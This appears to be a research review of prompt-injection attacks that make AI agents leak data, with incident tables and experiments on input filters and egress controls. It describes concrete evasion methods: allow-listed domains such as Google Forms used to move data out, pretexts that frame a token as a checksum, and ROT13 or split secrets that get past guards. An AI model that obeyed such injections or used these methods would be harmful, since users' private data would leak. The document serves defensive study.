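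Some attacks require no text from the attacker. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, did not check whether a user's click was genuine before running one of nine built-in tasks. Another extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. An input filter would find no malicious instruction because the task came from Anthropic. An egress control would not prevent the reading, though it could limit where Claude sent the data. The attacker first had to get the other extension into the user's browser, so this attack was harder to start than one that needs only a web page.

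### Why a domain is too broad a destination

A domain identifies whose server receives the data, but not who can read it afterward. Many useful services pass data between customers, including file storage, web forms and ticketing systems. If such a service accepts data from anyone, allow-listing its domain also lets an attacker use it to extract data.

A request that appears only to fetch content can also send data out. The email app Superhuman let its assistant display images from the domain Google uses for documents. Google Forms is on the same domain and, as Willison explains, can save data contained in the address of an ordinary page request. The assistant could therefore submit private data to an attacker's form by displaying an image. A rule that lets an agent read from a service but not write to it might not prevent this.

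In the Cowork case, the egress control did not check which account received the upload. A network firewall usually cannot check this, because encryption hides everything in a web request except the server's name. An upload to the attacker's account would therefore look the same as one to the user's. One solution is to send the agent's requests through a proxy, an intermediary program that decrypts them and checks that the key belongs to the user. Alternatively, the developer could keep the user's key outside the virtual machine and have the proxy attach it to every request, replacing any key the agent supplies.

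Checking the account is still not enough when people share data within a service. In June 2025, Cato Networks described an attack on an Atlassian connector that lets AI agents work with Jira tickets. An outsider submitted a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When an employee had an agent process the ticket, the agent could read internal data and write it into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. The agent was using the employee's account on the company's system, so the action would have passed a check on the domain and the account.

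A rule can catch that leak only if it checks who can read the ticket and whether they may see the data. Costa and colleagues' confidentiality labels can express such a rule, but the system then needs accurate information about the readers of every document and ticket, and it has to track private data through the agent's summaries. Banning replies to outsiders would defeat the purpose of a support agent. Willison recommends that a person at least confirm replies an attacker could see. This is easier to build, but the reviewer has to notice private data in an otherwise helpful answer.

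Some services, such as public request logs, are easier to exclude because they have no trusted recipient to specify unless the user has created an address there. Anthropic lets developers limit its web-fetching tool to chosen domains. Willison considers this a strong safeguard if none of those domains can pass data to an attacker, but he warns that domains meeting this condition are hard to find.

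### The incidents compared

The table includes the image and link cases. "None reported" means the published account describes no such check, though the product may have had one.

| Incident | Input check | Egress check | Cause of failure | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | None reported | None | Browser loaded images from any server | CSP with four permitted servers |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Injection classifier | Link filter and CSP | Email seemed to address a person; filter missed a link format; Teams passed data on | Removal of images and the missed link format from outside content |
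| Atlassian connector, 2025 | None reported | None reported | Attacker could read the ticket the agent wrote to | Unclear |
| Cursor with Jira, 2025 | Model's tendency to refuse key theft | None reported | Instructions described the key without naming it | Advice to connect only trusted sources |
| ForcedLeak, 2025 | Weak context validation | CSP | Expired domain still on the list | Corrected CSP and new Trusted URLs check |
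| Fellou, 2025 | None reported | None reported | Browser agent opened an address with private data in it | Unclear |
| Antigravity, 2025 | None reported | Browser allow-list | Default list included a public request log | None at publication |
| Superhuman, 2026 | None reported | CSP | Google Forms on a permitted domain saved the data | Fix by Superhuman |
| Cowork, 2026 | None reported | Network allow-list | Permitted API accepted the attacker's key | Update to restrict file access |
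| ZombieAgent, 2026 | None reported | Rule against altered addresses | Attacker prepared one address per character | Only publicly known links from emails |
| OpenAI log viewer, 2026 | None reported | Output filter in the application | Viewer displayed the blocked reply | Under way in January 2026 |
| OpenClaw in Telegram, 2026 | None reported | None on link previews | Telegram fetched the link | Setting that turns previews off |
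| SearchLeak, 2026 | Unspecified guardrails | Formatting filter and CSP | Filter ran too late; Bing passed data on | Fix on Microsoft's servers |
| Rovo, 2026 | None reported | Web-search setting | Setting left the address-opening tool active | None at publication |
| Grok, 2026 | Text-based guardrails | None | Filters could not read encrypted instructions | None by August 19, 2026 |
| SalesBleed, 2026 | None reported | Trusted URLs | Check misread some addresses; Slack fetched previews | Corrected check and confirmation for Slack posts |

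Every row describes a successful leak, so every check in the table either failed or did not apply. Readers therefore cannot tell which family of defenses is better by counting the failures in each column. The egress column has more entries partly because researchers describe the obstacles they had to work around. If an injection succeeds on the first try, they may never learn whether the product had an input filter.

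The reports also omit the number of blocked attempts. Ten published leaks could come from 20 attempts, a 50% failure rate for the defenses, or from 20,000, a 0.05% failure rate. Security researchers carried out nearly all of these attacks, so the reports also provide little evidence of how often criminals attempt them.

Most of the known fixes changed an egress check, although companies can also retrain a model or a filter without announcing it. Simonovich (2026) disclosed three more leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* on December 3, 2026. All three began with emails and required no click.

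## Experiments on input-side defenses

Experiments can show how many attacks a defense stops as well as how many it misses, unlike reports of published leaks. Until late 2025, most tests of input-side defenses used attacks collected in advance, and many defenses stopped nearly all of them. Then a team revised its attacks to target each defense and got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time. Newer models resist injections much better, but a low attack success rate can still mean several different things.

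### How each type works

A pattern rule removes or blocks text based on its form rather than its meaning. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 real attacks from GitHub against five models. Removing HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display, stopped every attack, but it also removed every legitimate instruction that developers had put in comments for their agents. An attacker who learns of the rule can use visible text instead.

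Another kind of rule rewrites the punctuation that an attacker could use to imitate the boundary between trusted and untrusted text. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026), such a rule lowered the attack success rate from 68% to 54% on GPT-4o mini and from 96% to 94% on GPT-4.1 mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the attacks with or without the rule, so the choice of model affected the success rate far more than the rule did.

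A trained classifier is usually a small language model fine-tuned on examples of injections and harmless text. It scores each new text, and the software blocks texts that score above a threshold. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested two production detectors with two small target models and found that attacks the detectors confidently passed succeeded about as often as those they caught, so the missed attacks were not mostly clumsy ones that the main model would ignore anyway. The success rates were 39% to 44% for the confidently passed attacks and 37% to 46% for the caught ones.

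Developers can also use a general-purpose model to check whether a text contains an attack. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) sets up this check like a trial, in which one model writes the case that the text is harmless and another writes the case that it is an attack.

Two other designs rely on a test the attacker isn't supposed to know about. DataSentinel gives a detector model a secret key to repeat and tells it to ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text probably contained an instruction that the model followed instead. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarize the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the tool results rather than the user's request.

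Markers leave the untrusted text in place but show the model where it begins and ends. The best-known version, Spotlighting, cut attack success from over 50% to below 2% in its developers' tests, according to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026). The developers warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it. Prompt sandwiching instead repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

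A plain warning in the prompt may do very little. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports a test in which a small open model summarized a document containing an injected tool call. The model made the call in 20 of 144 runs without a warning and 18 of 144 with one. A test this small could miss a modest benefit, and larger models may respond better to warnings.

The remaining approach trains the model to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text from a tool result has no authority. Model developers put injected instructions into training examples and reward the model for continuing with the user's task. StruQ and Meta SecAlign work this way, and Anthropic describes rewarding Claude for recognizing and refusing instructions planted in simulated web pages.

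### Twelve defenses against an attacker who adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defenses. Ten were mainly meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers from a model.

For each defense, the team chose the attack method it thought most likely to work. Its automated attacks run in a loop in which a program proposes candidate texts, scores how close each one comes to the attacker's goal, and uses the best to propose the next round. In the search version, a language model rewrites the most promising texts. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacking model's weights also change as it learns which texts work. The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people could write attacks by hand.

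Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had attack success rates as low as 1%, and Meta SecAlign's developers reported 2% for their model. Adaptive attacks on the ten injection defenses gave very different results from these fixed attacks.

| Defense | Type | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeated user request | Above 95% |
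| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | Above 90% |
| Prompt Guard | Classifier | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Google's proprietary detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Secret key | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The rates are not a ranking, because the team used different benchmarks for different defenses.

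The successful texts show why each defense failed. One text defeated prompt sandwiching by presenting the attacker's steps as something the agent had to do before it could complete the user's request. Repeating the request doesn't help, because the agent treats those steps as part of it. A text that got past the Protect AI detector looked like a note about company policy. Another defeated MELON by telling the model to ignore the injected steps if it was only summarizing, so the suspicious tool call never appeared in MELON's second run.

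Human competitors did even better than the automated attacks. On a selected set of scenarios and defenses, the search attack succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while the competitors as a group succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as broken if anyone in that large group succeeded, so the group's result is little evidence of what one attacker would achieve.

These conditions strongly favored the attacker. The search attack received each detector's confidence score after every attempt, and Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, regardless of the effort required. An attacker who sends a single email to a stranger's assistant gets no such feedback, unless the assistant uses an open detector that the attacker can practice on.

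Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. Five of them had also helped design CaMeL, which was not among the twelve defenses they tested.

The study changed how developers are expected to test their defenses. Anthropic now cites it when warning that testing against a fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security.

### What newer models have changed

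Nasr and colleagues pointed to a more successful approach from image recognition, where models were trained against attacks that a program kept improving during the training. This had produced real robustness, while training on a fixed set of attacks had failed. OpenAI now does something similar, using an automated attacker called GPT-Red to train its models against prompt injection.

*SecPO* (2026) found that training against attacks raised the average number of queries to the target model in a successful attack from 109 to 227, and the average cost from $5.92 to $34.90. The increase is substantial, but $35 is still very little to pay for access to a company's files.

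The largest published gains are in the laboratories' own reports. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) includes a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks from a red-teaming competition with 28 scenarios, selected because they worked well across several models. Against Opus 5 without added safeguards, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. The rates for the previous version, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%.

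OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had rates of 3.1% and 20.0% on the same benchmark. Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards, so the comparison probably doesn't favor Claude in that respect. However, the benchmark is a fixed set of attacks that nobody revised against Opus 5.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a similar improvement. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. On a larger Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra with safeguards on, compared with 27.0% against Sol.

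Astra's 8.5% was measured on the larger set and Opus 5's 2.0% on the smaller one, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Sol's rate was 27.0% on the larger set and 20.0% on the smaller one. If Astra's rate fell in the same proportion, it would be about 6.3% on the smaller set. This is only a rough guess, but the difference between the sets probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Even the ranking of models can change with the attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, did best in OpenAI's indirect tests, where 2.94% of attacks succeeded against it and 3.77% against Sol. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Luna did much worse than Sol, at 43.9% within 15 attempts. Of the five models in the GitHub study, only Luna complied with any of the real attacks (8 of 43). Companies often choose small, fast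 models for agents that process every new message, so these agents may be the most exposed to injections.

### The model alone and the model with safeguards

Anthropic also ran tests that let attackers refine their attacks. It considers these conditions generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually can't optimize against the exact system they target. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, though it had practiced on earlier models and not on Opus 5. Shade also had 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios, in which the model operates a screen. For browsing, Anthropic used attacks by professional red-teamers in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each.

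The table shows the percentage of successful attempts against each model without safeguards, except in the last column. All the models reasoned before acting.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browsing | Browsing with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 3.70 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03 | 7.14 | 31.5 | 0.08 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 2.25 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 29.7 | 0 |

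Mythos 5 shows how much the setting matters. It did slightly better than Opus 5 in coding but was eight times as vulnerable in browsing. A company that had seen only the coding result would have badly underestimated its vulnerability as a browser agent.

The zeros in the last column are for auto mode, which combines input filtering with a second defense. Its probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and its classifier blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic didn't test the probes separately in the browsing scenarios, so these figures don't show how many attacks each part stopped.

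The coding and computer-use tests measured the probes separately. In coding, the probes cut the rate of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%. For Mythos 5, the rate barely changed, from 0.45% to 0.41%. In computer use, the probes lowered the rate for Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% to 5.11%. The probes clearly help in some settings, but none of these results comes close to zero.

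An earlier browser test suggests that better filters can make a large difference. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones, which included better classifiers and a better way of steering the model after a detection. Anthropic said that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk.

Even with zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios, up to about 2.3% of real scenarios could be vulnerable, at the 95% confidence level, if the 129 were a random sample of real ones. They were not a random sample, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the red-teamers could revise their attacks with auto mode switched on.

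### What repeated tries do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, *p* is 0.002 and *n* is 15, which gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or 3.0%. The reported figure was 2.0%. Rounding can't explain the whole difference, because even 0.15% per attempt, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

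The same thing happens in other tests, often much more strongly.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, browsing | 3.70% | 10 | 31.4% | 8.5% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66.1% | 7.1% |

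The observed rates are lower because successes cluster. Some scenarios are easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so many successful attempts occur in scenarios where the attacker had already succeeded. In the computer-use test, which made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario.

Clustering could fully account for the Gray Swan result. Suppose, for example, that attacks succeed 5.6% of the time in one of the 28 scenarios and never in the others. The average success rate is then 0.2% per attempt. Over 15 attempts, the attacker has a 58% chance of succeeding at least once in the weak scenario and no chance elsewhere, which averages to 2.1%. The real successes may be spread differently.

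In the browsing test, about 48 of 1,290 attack attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in 11 scenarios. Within those scenarios, more than 40% of attempts succeeded. The average success rate therefore overstates the risk to an agent that does only tasks on which every attempt failed. But an attacker who knows which tasks are vulnerable will choose them, so the average understates the danger to an agent that does any of those tasks.

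Resending the same prompt helps an attacker less than trying new ones. For the small model in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, the estimated chance of success within ten attempts was 99.6% with fresh prompts and 93.6% with one prompt resent. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the direction makes sense because a prompt that the model has ignored once is more likely than average to fail again.

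Attackers are more likely to succeed when they can try repeatedly. According to figures VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, a single attempt against a model operating a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts without safeguards had been independent, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some scenarios evidently resisted all of them.

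Clustering matters less to an attacker who targets many people at once. If 10,000 agents each read one attack that works 0.2% of the time, an average of 20 will follow it, whether or not their failures are related.

### What a low rate can mean

A test measures only the attacks and goals its designers included. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) points out that researchers often try many wordings for a few chosen goals, such as making a payment to a stranger, while leaving other harmful outcomes untested. An attacker could instead aim for an almost correct answer with one fact changed or one private detail added. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in industrial documents and found that, in every task, attacks that falsified information succeeded more often than any other kind. They succeeded 74% to 97% of the time, compared with 61% to 71% for exfiltration.

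A model can also lose much of its apparent resistance in a new setting. *ANGLER* (2026) used an adaptive attacker against web agents. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost never engaged with pop-ups and other distractions, but prompt injections succeeded against them 32.5% and 32.9% of the time. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), where models including GPT-6 Astra controlled robot arms, indirect injections succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases. Those percentages appear to represent 9 or 10 successes in 11 cases, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of its exact size.

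The attacker's training also complicates comparisons between companies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also used Shade, notes that this attacker had trained against Claude models. It may therefore be better at finding weaknesses in Claude than in models it hasn't trained against.

An attack can fail without the model recognizing it. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) checked that the injected text had reached the agent and found that in most failed attacks, the agent ignored the text and carried on without mentioning it, rather than refusing. This still protects the user, but the protection may depend on where the text was. GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times as often in a documentation file as in another location. An attacker may be able to get an overlooked instruction noticed just by moving it, but can't easily argue a model out of a deliberate refusal.

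Other agents refuse more openly. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) analyzed 14,560 runs and classified 68.4% as explicit refusals. In another 21.6%, the injected text reached the model without achieving even part of its goal. Attacks at least partly influenced the agent in 7.6% of runs according to one judge and 12.6% according to another. The difference came mostly from disagreement about partial compliance.

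A model that can recognize an attack may still follow it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested models as detectors and then gave them the underlying task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the page as an attack when asked to look for one. A separate check by the same model could therefore stop many attacks that the model would follow while working on a task. Similarly, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reports that signals inside a model that an injection is present poorly predict whether the model will obey it.

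Attacks can also fail because the agent has stopped working. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) examined 110 attacks that succeeded against an undefended agent but failed once a defense was on. In 76 of them, the defended agent made no tool calls and only wrote out a plan. The benchmark counted each of these as a success for the defense. In *INFUSE* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an attack success rate of 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut its runs short, so the low figure isn't evidence of resistance.

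Scoring rules can also make a defense look stronger than it is. *Heads of Security* (2026) measured a 5% attack success rate for Meta SecAlign on a benchmark where the defense's own test software had reported 0.5%. The two tests used different prompt layouts and cases, and the defense's software counted unusable answers as failed attacks.

If a defense changes the agent's route through a task, the agent may never open the page with the injection. *MetaPI* (2026) therefore reports two attack success rates. Suppose there are 100 attacks, the agent never encounters 40 of them, and 6 succeed. The net rate, which describes the whole system, is 6%. The effective rate is 10%, because it counts only the 60 attacks the agent encountered.

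### False alarms and lost work

Fewer studies measure how much input-side defenses disrupt ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues found that the detectors they tested already flagged more harmless data than other kinds of defense did. Lowering the detection threshold enough to catch their policy-style attacks would have produced considerably more false positives.

BrowseSafe++ found a similar trade-off among general-purpose models used as detectors. Those with better overall detection scores usually raised more false alarms. Checking a page in several forms, such as its visible text and its code, helped find more attacks. One model's detection rate rose from 74% to 88% when an alarm on any form was enough to flag the page. But each additional check also increases the chance of blocking a harmless page.

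A model can resist an injection without completing the user's task. In the GitHub study, Claude Sonnet completed the legitimate task and pointed out the injection in 24 of 43 cases, while Claude Haiku did so in 12 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 3. An agent that refuses the whole task keeps its data safe but lets an attacker stop its work by adding a suspicious sentence to a document. INFUSE also found that injections reduced how often agents completed their tasks.

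In one benchmark, 140 attacks still succeeded against SecPO's trained model, and in 75 of them the model also completed the user's task. In those cases, the user would have received the expected result and had little reason to check for anything else.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards report attack results without false-alarm rates. No attacks succeeded against auto mode in these tests, but that result would be less impressive if auto mode also blocked many legitimate actions, which the tests don't measure.

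Input-side defenses also can't stop a leak that begins without an attack. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Astra sent data where it should not have in 4.3% of these deliberately difficult tests. The rate was 4.5% under the default confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask for approval.

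## Experiments on egress controls

Several experiments on egress controls reported no leaks. Some of these results are good evidence that the controls work, but others follow from how the researchers defined a leak and would have been the same against any attacker. Most of the experiments also used small or older models, so they are more useful for comparing defenses than for estimating how often a current product would leak.

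### An allow-list against a small model

Lan and colleagues at eBay ran their page-summarizing agent on a small open model, qwen2.5:7b. They varied where on the page the injected instruction appeared (four places), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether it was to send the secret to the attacker's server whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

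At least one request reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. In another 120 runs, which used harmless pages, the agent never contacted that server, so the injections caused the leaks.

Lan and colleagues then tested eight defenses, with 30 runs each. They used only the version of the attack that puts the instruction in the page's body and sends the secret whole.

| Defense | Agent tried to send the secret | Secret got out |
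|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Markers around the page's text | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and markers | 57% | 57% |
| Domain allow-list | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The warning helped somewhat, but markers alone made no difference. Adding markers to the warning reduced leaks from 20 to 17 in 30 runs, which could easily be chance.

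With the allow-list, the model followed the injected instruction every time, and the software blocked every resulting request. But Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker's domain that no reasonable list would contain. The test therefore confirms that the check ran on every call, which matters because some products have left such checks out of certain apps. It doesn't show how well the list would work against an attacker who sends the data through a permitted service, as researchers did with Bing in SearchLeak. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and mention hijacked subdomains and trusted sites that redirect visitors elsewhere.

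The filter for suspicious addresses looks weaker than its result of zero suggests. It blocks numeric addresses, some cheap domain endings and paths that contain words such as "steal" or "collect". The attack addresses printed in the paper contain the word "collect", so an attacker might get past the path rule just by renaming a path.

### Filters that had little to catch

The keyword filter searches outgoing addresses for words such as "password" and "token". The entropy filter blocks values longer than ten characters if their entropy, a measure of randomness that some data-loss prevention tools use, is above 4.0 bits per character. Nothing leaked past either filter, but the agent tried to send the secret in only 7 of 30 runs with the keyword filter and in none with the entropy filter.

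Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes reformatted the secret and avoided random-looking values while the entropy filter was active. But a filter that reads a finished request can't change what the model writes unless the model knows about the filter or has seen an earlier request refused. Lan and colleagues describe the filters without mentioning any notice to the model. Until someone explains the missing attempts, these two zeros are weak evidence about the filters.

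The entropy filter would have missed the example key in the paper. In that 20-character key, 14 characters appear once and two appear three times each. Its entropy is 14 × 0.05 × log₂ 20 + 2 × 0.15 × log₂(20/3), or about 3.85 bits per character, which is below the threshold.

### Secrets sent in pieces

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. At least one request reached the attacker in 77% of runs with a split secret and 99% of runs with a whole one, averaged over the eight combinations of each kind. The model had to keep track of four pieces over several tool calls and could make a mistake at each step. An attacker needs all four pieces, but Lan and colleagues don't report how often all four arrived.

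Another of the paper's measures, the share of runs in which sensitive data appeared in the first request, is hard to trust. It fell from 97% for whole secrets to 26% for split ones, but the figure for split secrets across the first three requests is 16%. Under the paper's definition, the three-request figure can't be lower than the first-request figure.

Neither the keyword filter nor the entropy filter was tested on a split secret. Judging by their rules, both would do badly. A four-character piece is too short for the entropy filter to examine, and it is shorter than every word on the keyword list except "auth". An allow-list would treat each piece the same way as the whole key.

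Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, tested text matching on slow leaks in replies but not in tool calls. They wrote 50 artificial 20-turn conversations in which a credential leaked a little at a time over four to eight turns. Searching for the secret's text caught none of these leaks. A monitor that estimated how much each reply revealed and added up the estimates over the conversation caught 90% and blocked no harmless conversations. It missed leaks in conversations that ended before the total reached its limit. The test is small and the researchers built it themselves, but it illustrates why checking each message separately is not enough.

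### Rewording the attack

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) studied how much an attack's wording matters. They gave each agent a fake secret token, a web page to summarize and a rule that the token could go to only one trusted server. The agent then took a single step, either posting data to a server or finishing with a reply. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent leaked the token after reading the poisoned version of the page but not after reading a clean version.

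Rahman and Kim found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, resisted ten plainly worded types of injection in all 200 trials. They then reworded the injections to present the same leak as routine data handling. One page called the token a checksum that the request needed, and another called it a configuration value. Both worked on GPT-4o in all 20 trials. Pages that gave the attacker's server a name resembling the trusted one worked in 40% to 70% of trials, and two of the seven rewordings never worked. Five of the six models tested were much more vulnerable to the reworded attacks than to the plain ones.

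An attacker who already has a working page can improve it with little effort. Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of the checksum page, and their success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52%. An attacker who tried three of them at random would have about a 96% chance of at least one success. Inventing a new pretext was much harder. None of the 13 pages they wrote with new pretexts worked in 130 trials.

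The confidentiality rule did little to stop the reworded attacks. Removing it raised their success rate only from 31.9% to 38.1%, about as much as the results varied between identical runs. Rahman and Kim conclude that the attacks succeeded because the model did not treat adding a checksum as disclosing a secret, not because it was talked out of refusing. How well such a rule works also depends on its wording. A rule against sending the token "in any form" stopped all 120 attempts, but a version that only listed the forbidden behaviors let 39 of 80 through.

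A separate input detector did far better, flagging the attack in all 80 trials and raising no false alarms on the clean pages. Rahman and Kim used the smaller GPT-4o mini for this and asked it only to judge whether a page contained instructions to disclose, log, sign, encode or transmit a secret. This is a strong result for input filtering, although they call it an upper bound because they had told the detector what to look for. They also did not try attacks revised to get past the detector, the kind that defeated most of the defenses Nasr and colleagues tested.

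### Encoding the secret

Rahman and Kim also built an egress guard that blocks any request that would send the token anywhere except the trusted server. The guard has to recognize the token, so they changed the pages to ask for it in disguised forms. They tested GPT-4o without a guard, with a guard that looked for the exact token, and with a guard that decoded common encodings first. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with 20 trials for each form.

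| Form of the token | No guard | Exact match | Decoding guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Hexadecimal | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Base64 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Separated by hyphens | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Separated by spaces | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| ROT13 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shifted by three letters | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact-match guard stopped only the plain token. The decoding guard stopped all six forms it was written for, but not ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. A developer could add ROT13 to the guard in a few minutes, but an attacker could switch to another encoding just as quickly.

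The model's ability partly limits which encodings an attack can use. When Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o directly to encode the token, it never produced correct base32 in ten tries. It could do the three-letter shift perfectly, so the zero for that form means the model ignored the page, not that the guard would have worked. Stronger models can presumably handle more encodings, which would make leaks harder for the guard to block.

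The input detector flagged all 30 pages with instructions to use encodings the guard did not cover. Encoding the token hides it from a check on outgoing data, but the instruction to encode it is still readable on the page. In the attack on Grok, by contrast, the instruction itself was encrypted.

The agent took only one step, so the experiment did not test what a real agent might do after its request is blocked, such as trying again in another form or sending the token in pieces. Rahman and Kim think the guard would likely fail in these cases.

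### Defenses that never look for the secret

An allow-list doesn't have this problem, because ROT13 doesn't change where a request goes. Rahman and Kim compared an allow-list with four other setups, this time in an agent built on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Channel separation puts the web page in a part of the prompt reserved for untrusted text. SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta SecAlign, also trains the model to ignore instructions in that part. The last setup is a planner/reader split, which uses CaMeL's central idea but not its labels or policies. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks.

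| Defense | Reworded attacks | Encodings unknown to the guard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Channel separation | 38.8 | 6.7 |
| SecAlign | 32.5 | 16.7 |
| Allow-list | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Planner/reader split | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A setup error does not explain SecAlign's result. On a simple injection of the kind SecAlign was trained to resist, the ordinary model obeyed all 20 times and SecAlign never did. But SecAlign was trained on text tasks, and Rahman and Kim used it in an agent that calls tools, so the fair conclusion is that its protection did not carry over to that agent. They don't rank the three setups that leaked, because they ran each only once and results vary between runs. For example, the same GPT-4o test gave 40.0% in one run and 31.9% in another.

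In the planner/reader split, the model that reads the page doesn't have the token, so it can't leak it. The split agent produced a good summary in 9 of 10 ordinary tasks, but summarizing is an easy case because the planner doesn't need the page's contents. Rahman and Kim mention one slip by the planner in 100 runs, which is hard to reconcile with the zero they report for the same set of attacks.

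### The ChatGPT product

Rahman and Kim put four of their pages online. Using their own account, they mentioned a fake token to ChatGPT and later in the same conversation asked it to summarize the pages. ChatGPT did not leak the token in any of the 48 valid trials, although GPT-4o had followed the instructions on some of the same pages every time when they used it directly. With 48 trials, the true leak rate could still be as high as 7.4%.

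The test can't establish that an egress control caused this result. ChatGPT may have used a different model, a stricter system prompt, an injection classifier or a tool that cleans web pages. The only visible clue suggests an input-side defense, since ChatGPT explicitly refused the request on one page and explained what was wrong with it. Rahman and Kim also counted a leak only if the token appeared in the reply, and they connected no tools that could send data elsewhere. Counting only leaks in the reply would have missed 95% of the successful attacks in Lan and colleagues' experiment.

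### Fifteen thousand attacks on an output filter

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, by the company Swept AI and the University of Michigan, used a much more persistent attacker. A Gemini 2.5 Pro model tried to extract three secrets from the system prompt of a chatbot that ran on the same model. It sent ten messages per round, rewrote the most successful ones and continued for up to 500 rounds. The attacker was the chatbot's user, so this was direct injection. The chatbot had no tools.

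Every other defense the team tested alone failed. An input filter that combined fixed patterns with a language-model classifier failed first, in round 39. Repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt worked longest, until round 277. The output filter, alone or combined with the other defenses, had no recorded leaks. The paper reports a total of 15,000 attacks, although its six runs of 5,000 add up to 30,000.

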